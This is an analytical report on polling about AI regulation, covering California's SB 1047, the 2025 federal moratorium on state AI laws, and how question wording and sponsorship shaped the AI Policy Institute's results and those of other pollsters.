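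Their opening question was worded more plainly than AIPI's earlier ones. It described the bill as requiring safety protocols, audits and certification, setting up a state board and letting the attorney general sue. It then gave the opponents' argument, similar to Ball's, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which matters for competition and even for safety research. The supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons came next. According to the AI Policy Institute, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

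That is close to the 65% and 25% that AIPI found on its own in early August, so AIPI's wording probably added little to its headline figures. But the bill's lead shrank when the pollsters went on to ask which side people agreed with, first after presenting more arguments and then after listing the bill's supporters and opponents.

| Question | With supporters | With opponents | Democrats with supporters | Republicans with supporters |
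|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |
| Which side's arguments they agreed with more | 54% | 28% | 61% | 46% |
| Which side they agreed with, after reading who was on each | 48% | 33% | 50% | 47% |

Asking about arguments instead of the bill probably doesn't fully explain the fall from 62% to 54%. When AIPI asked both kinds of question in July, the results were almost the same, at 59% and 57%. In September, though, respondents also read that lawmakers should deal with AI's current harms first and leave long-term risks to the federal government. Those arguments seem to have persuaded respondents more than July's arguments about red tape and fear mongering.

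The last question listed Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large union among the supporters, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed among the opponents. Support fell by 11 points among Democrats and hardly moved among Republicans, as one might expect when two prominent Democrats oppose a bill and Musk supports it. The names may not explain all of the change, because the question also included each side's arguments, including a warning about the burden on startups.

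AIPI's headline, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it", was based on the poll's opening question. On the last question, the ratio was about 1.5, though the bill still led by 15 points. A real campaign over the bill, with well-known people on both sides, would have looked more like the last question than the first.

The poll also found that, if Congress did not act, 47% wanted California to take the lead on regulating AI, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate it, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Chamber had asked whether federal or state policy would be best, without mentioning that Congress might do nothing, and 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. The two results are compatible, because many people may prefer a federal law but still want a state law if there is no federal one.

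The poll Colson and Ball agreed on is the best single measure of opinion on the bill, because Ball wanted the bill to fail and had helped write the questions. It was still not neutral in every respect. AIPI ran it on opt-in panels, and Ball spoke for only one kind of opponent. The Chamber would surely have wanted more about jobs and costs.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, presents the collaboration as the supporters' response to the Chamber's poll. AIPI said the collaboration followed criticism of polls showing support. Ball did not mention the poll when he discussed the bill and its veto on the Lawfare podcast in October. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that, "given public sentiment about AI", a broad alliance against the technology might be the easiest path for the safety movement,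 so he evidently did not think the public was on the industry's side.

### The co-sponsor's 80%

Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had commissioned the national YouGov poll of September 2024. Its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), led with the result from a question that made people choose between signing and rejecting the bill. The 78% from the question that allowed people to be unsure is a better comparison with Colson and Ball's 62%.

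YouGov's respondents read no arguments against the bill. Economic Security Project Action stated in its question that companies would test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or help create biological weapons. The wording probably explains most of the 16-point difference in support. The voters differed too, but a national sample should, if anything, have been less favourable, because California leans Democratic and Democrats liked the bill more than Republicans did.

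The release said the result echoed an earlier poll by David Binder Research, in which 77% of Californians favoured the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, another co-sponsor, had commissioned that poll in May. Its question described the bill in almost the same words as YouGov's, including the references to the power grid and biological weapons, so the similar results show that the description was popular in both samples. They are weak evidence of how the bill would fare once people had heard from its opponents. Three weeks earlier, Teri Olle, who led the co-sponsor's California arm, had called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Her own side's question was more accurate than the Chamber's, but it was also one-sided.

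### The votes and the veto

The state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before AIPI had polled on it. In late August, after three favourable AIPI polls, the amended bill passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Senate opposition had grown since May, so the polls do not seem to have won votes there, although they may have kept some legislators from defecting.

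Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out large models when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Rozenshtein found the message "extremely puzzling", because Newsom worried about innovation and also complained that the bill covered too few models.

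Supporters of the bill suspected other motives. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign. Lovely thought that Pelosi's public opposition had probably been decisive, while Astral Codex Ten pointed to Newsom's donors and allies, especially the investor Ron Conway. These guesses by people on the losing side fit the timing and the money, but nobody has produced direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Olle blamed the tech industry's influence and again cited the "vast majority" of voters who wanted action on AI safety.

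AIPI had tried to make a veto look politically risky. In the headline of its late August release, it said voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. But the risk looked smaller in its July poll. A third of voters had no opinion on whether he should sign, and 47% said a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. It would make 38% more likely to vote for that representative and 16% less likely, they said, but people tend to overstate how much a single issue will affect their vote.

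## National polls and the fight over state laws, 2024 to 2026

While AIPI was polling Californians about SB 1047, it also polled voters nationally about AI policies in the news. It gave most of those results first to Politico or TIME. In 2025, when Congress came close to barring states from regulating AI, the prominent polls came from other groups.

### Who got which poll

| Fieldwork | Subject | Outlet | Respondents | Reported margin |
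|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | The Senate's AI "roadmap" | Politico | Nearly 1,500 | 5 points |
| Late June 2024 | Competition with China | TIME | 1,040 | 3.4 points |
| July 2024 | AI policy in a second Trump term | Politico | Nearly 1,000 | Not given |
| January 19 to 21, 2025 | Export controls, security rules, a ban | Transformer, apparently | 1,228 | 3.5 points |
| June 10 to 11, 2026 | Federal safety rules | Published by AIPI itself | 1,007 | 4.2 points |

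Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy, and only the file name of the results links it to the January poll.

The only confirmed Axios stories on AIPI polls are the two from 2023, with none known from 2024 or 2025. Axios was still covering such polls in 2026. For *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026), it had first access to a survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs.

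The outlets described AIPI differently. TIME said AIPI advocates "a more cautious path", and Politico called it "pro-regulation" in June 2024. In July, Politico called it the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute" and did not mention its position, which made it sound like a neutral pollster.

The roadmap was a list of legislative priorities from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Robertson (2024), in *Voters like the Senate’s AI ‘road map,’ with an asterisk*, reported that more than half of voters supported it and 11% opposed it, though over a third were still unsure after hearing what it contained. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats supported federal money for testing the safety of advanced AI, compared with 38% of Republicans.

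The July poll asked about Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reported that "only" 43% of Republicans favoured repeal, 20 points more than among Democrats. He did not give the share of Republicans who opposed it, and with so many people undecided, 43% could have been the most common view in the party. On regulation in general, 29% wanted Trump to be as strict as possible, 38% wanted him to remove barriers but add safety rules, 4% wanted no regulation, and 29% were not sure. Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

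### Racing China

TIME presented its exclusive as evidence that voters doubt the case for racing China. In both parties, 75% of voters preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to developing AI as fast as possible so that the US would be the first to have extremely powerful systems. But in the poll question, the careful approach also meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The fast approach came with no comparable benefit and no warning of what might happen if China got there first, so a voter who feared China could easily have chosen the careful approach.

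AIPI's other questions that summer gave people more reason to want speed, and caution won by smaller margins. In the TIME poll, 50% wanted the US to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. In the July poll, AIPI asked whether Trump should put keeping Americans safe from AI ahead of staying ahead of China. Safety won by 15 points, with support from 48% of Trump's voters and the same share of Biden's.

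The July poll also offered a choice between secure models that China could not exploit and less secure ones that might protect free speech. Respondents preferred the secure models by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that people worried much more about China when the question changed slightly. But the change was large, because the question now weighed concern about China against free speech instead of safety. People may have cared most about safety and least about free speech in AI models.

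Fox News later got a result similar to AIPI's 75% with a better sample. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly polled 1,001 people drawn at random from a national voter file, most of them by phone. The poll question gave a reason for each side.

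Agreement between the parties is less certain. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of Republicans said being the leader in AI was important, compared with 34% of Democrats. AIPI's question about whether to develop AI carefully or quickly would not have shown that difference.

### A ban, mandates or nothing

In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran a poll comparing three policies two at a time. Its *AIPI Toplines* gives the full wording. A "ban" would make it illegal to build larger AI systems until research proved them safe. "Safety mandates" would let companies release their most advanced models only after a government board had certified them. "No regulation" would make users solely responsible for illegal uses. AIPI repeated the comparisons in June 2026 with some changes.

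| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Safety mandates or a ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. In January 2025, 48% chose a ban over no regulation, but only 20% chose it over mandates. Most of those who preferred a ban to no regulation evidently wanted some kind of rule and had no milder option to pick. Colson had told TIME the previous summer that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" of development with guardrails when AIPI offered it.

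Weak alternatives also raised support for the mandates. Few people in Washington proposed freeing AI developers from all responsibility, and AIPI's comparisons did not include voluntary standards or existing law as an option.

The mandates also became milder between the two polls. In 2026, AIPI dropped the government board and asked only whether companies should have to meet safety and security standards. The rise from 73% to 78% is therefore poor evidence that voters had come to want stricter rules. The 15-point rise in support for a ban over no regulation is better evidence, because the wording of that question barely changed. The share of voters who were unsure fell from 34% to 19%, while support for no regulation stayed about the same. Some of the shift may still have come from the sample, since AIPI polled likely voters in 2026 and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

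AIPI made a more misleading change to another question. In January 2025, 52% ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies above developers' freedom to innovate, and 27% chose the reverse. By June 2026, the result was 71% to 17%, but AIPI had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option.

The January poll also included a small test of one-sided wording. When AIPI described mandatory cybersecurity standards as protection against foreign theft, 68% supported them and 9% opposed them. It then gave the same respondents arguments from both sides, including the burden on innovation, and asked whom they agreed with. This time 64% agreed with supporters of the standards and 15% with opponents, reducing the lead from 59 points to 49.

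### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senators discussed a five-year version, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

As far as is known, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did no polling in this fight, and it lists no poll on the moratorium among its releases. The best-known figures came from Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, two other opponents of the measure. Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, had led 77 organizations in asking Congress to reject it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, had also warned against preemption. On the other side, TechNet, a network of technology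 executives, commissioned a poll whose results favoured a single national policy.

Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports on Echelon Insights' May survey of 1,022 voters. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* (2025) covers 763 people who voted in 2024. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) summarises a Morning Consult survey of 2,065 registered voters.

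| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Putting a ten-year bar on state regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | "We shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% agreed |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy, or states mandating their own | 76% national, 24% states |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | The moratorium | 55% opposed, 18% in favour, 27% unsure |
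| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state regulation through a military spending bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |

Common Sense Media's two questions produced results 22 points apart, 81% and 59%. The 81% agreed with a statement that called AI exciting but risky and used the words "force" and "sidelines" to describe the moratorium. The 59% figure is the better measure, and it is close to the Institute for Family Studies' 55%.

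TechNet's 76% does not contradict them. Its respondents chose between a national policy and state policies "after learning about AI development laws", with no option to be unsure. The House bill would have removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. Many people could prefer a national law and still oppose the bill.

Responses to AIPI's own question a year later, in June 2026, fit this reading. 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% said states should set their own rules, and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passed a law. AIPI added the 20% and the 50% and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. TechNet could add the 16% and the 50% and report that 66% would not let states regulate once Congress had acted. The 50% objected to preemption without a federal law, but probably not to preemption itself.

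The May and June polls came out before the Senate voted, but there is no evidence that they influenced senators. A week before the vote, Axios (2025) reported that the proposal had already divided Republicans.

### Other sponsors, other methods

Polls by groups with no stake in AIPI's campaign generally support its main finding, that most Americans want more caution and more rules. They differ more on who should make the rules and on how much the parties agree.

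The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports on a probability panel of 1,330 adult citizens. Of these respondents, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too little," by 77% to 53%. That 24-point gap is much wider than the five-point gap on AIPI's June 2026 question about guardrails. Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while a Republican was president, which probably made some Republicans more forgiving.

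The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents, then gives them arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides check the material first. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports responses to arguments about regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, and between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

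This is strong evidence that support for regulation is not just a result of pollsters hiding the objections. It is weaker evidence about AIPI's concerns, because the Maryland survey covered deepfakes, autonomous weapons, and decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. The survey also used opt-in panels, including Cint, which supplied AIPI's respondents in 2026, so it does little to test whether such panels attract people unusually worried about AI.

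Two later polls are closer to AIPI's subject. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held this view in an AP-NORC Center survey. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.

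Eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll wanted to go carefully with AI, but not all of them wanted the government in charge. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

### How much voters care

Support for AI regulation is weak evidence that the issue decides anyone's vote. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this was a prediction about politics rather than a statement of their own priorities. AIPI's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* reports that three-quarters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI to one who would not, but the candidates in that question differed on nothing else. In the same poll, the largest group did not know whether they trusted Biden or Trump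 more on AI.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tried to measure how candidates' positions on AI affect votes, using an experiment for the Institute for Family Studies. Their survey covered almost 6,200 people, with large samples in six states. They told each person about one congressional candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in strongly Republican states but not elsewhere.

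Because Toscano and Stone assigned the positions at random, they could compare one position fairly with another. They also warned against taking people's statements about changing their votes too literally. Real candidates also have positions on prices and immigration, which may matter far more.

In the same survey, 38% of parents worried about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects, while 51% worried about their children's health and 50% about crime. AI had become a common worry within a few years, but not the main one. It may still matter to politicians because of the money involved. Axios reported in 2026 that rival political action committees, one backed by Anthropic and the other by technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, were preparing to reward or punish candidates over AI.

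### AIPI's wording test

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) addressed the issue of wording by comparing eight questions about federal oversight. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and oversight led by at least five to two on every question.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
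| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question with the best result included no counterargument. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that respondents chose guardrails by 78% to 8% without first reading an argument against them. The question on formal review or light-touch oversight did mention red tape and slower innovation, and respondents still preferred formal review by 68% to 20%. Leaving out objections may have increased the majority for guardrails, but it did not create that majority.

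The eight questions differ in policy as well as wording, so comparing them cannot show how much the wording matters. To measure that, AIPI would have had to give random groups different wordings for the same policy, as YouGov did in 2023. AIPI said it had used such split samples for several subjects, but the toplines do not list separate groups or group sizes for any of the policy questions, although they do give the number of respondents for two background questions that only some people answered. If everyone answered all eight policy questions, those who had already supported a review may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with that.

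The test also does not address bias in the sample. AIPI said YouGov had repeated some of its questions in 2023, with the same wording, and got similar results. That is some reassurance about AIPI's supplier, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel.

Support for banning new data centres depended on the alternative AIPI offered, and this was the clearest effect in the survey. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban new ones in their community. When the data centres came with AI guardrails, including help for displaced workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centres.

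AIPI later announced that guardrails turned majority opposition into "majority support", but support with guardrails was only 47%. AIPI also reported that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures come from a third question in which the only other choice was data centres without guardrails. When Democrats could refuse data centres altogether, they split evenly, 44% to 44%.

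AIPI also called partisan differences "negligible", and they were small on most of the survey's safety questions. But a few months later, it polled on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by Trump and six AI companies, and found support from 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. The June questions had described policies not yet associated with either party, while Trump's signature on the accord was enough to produce a 28-point gap.
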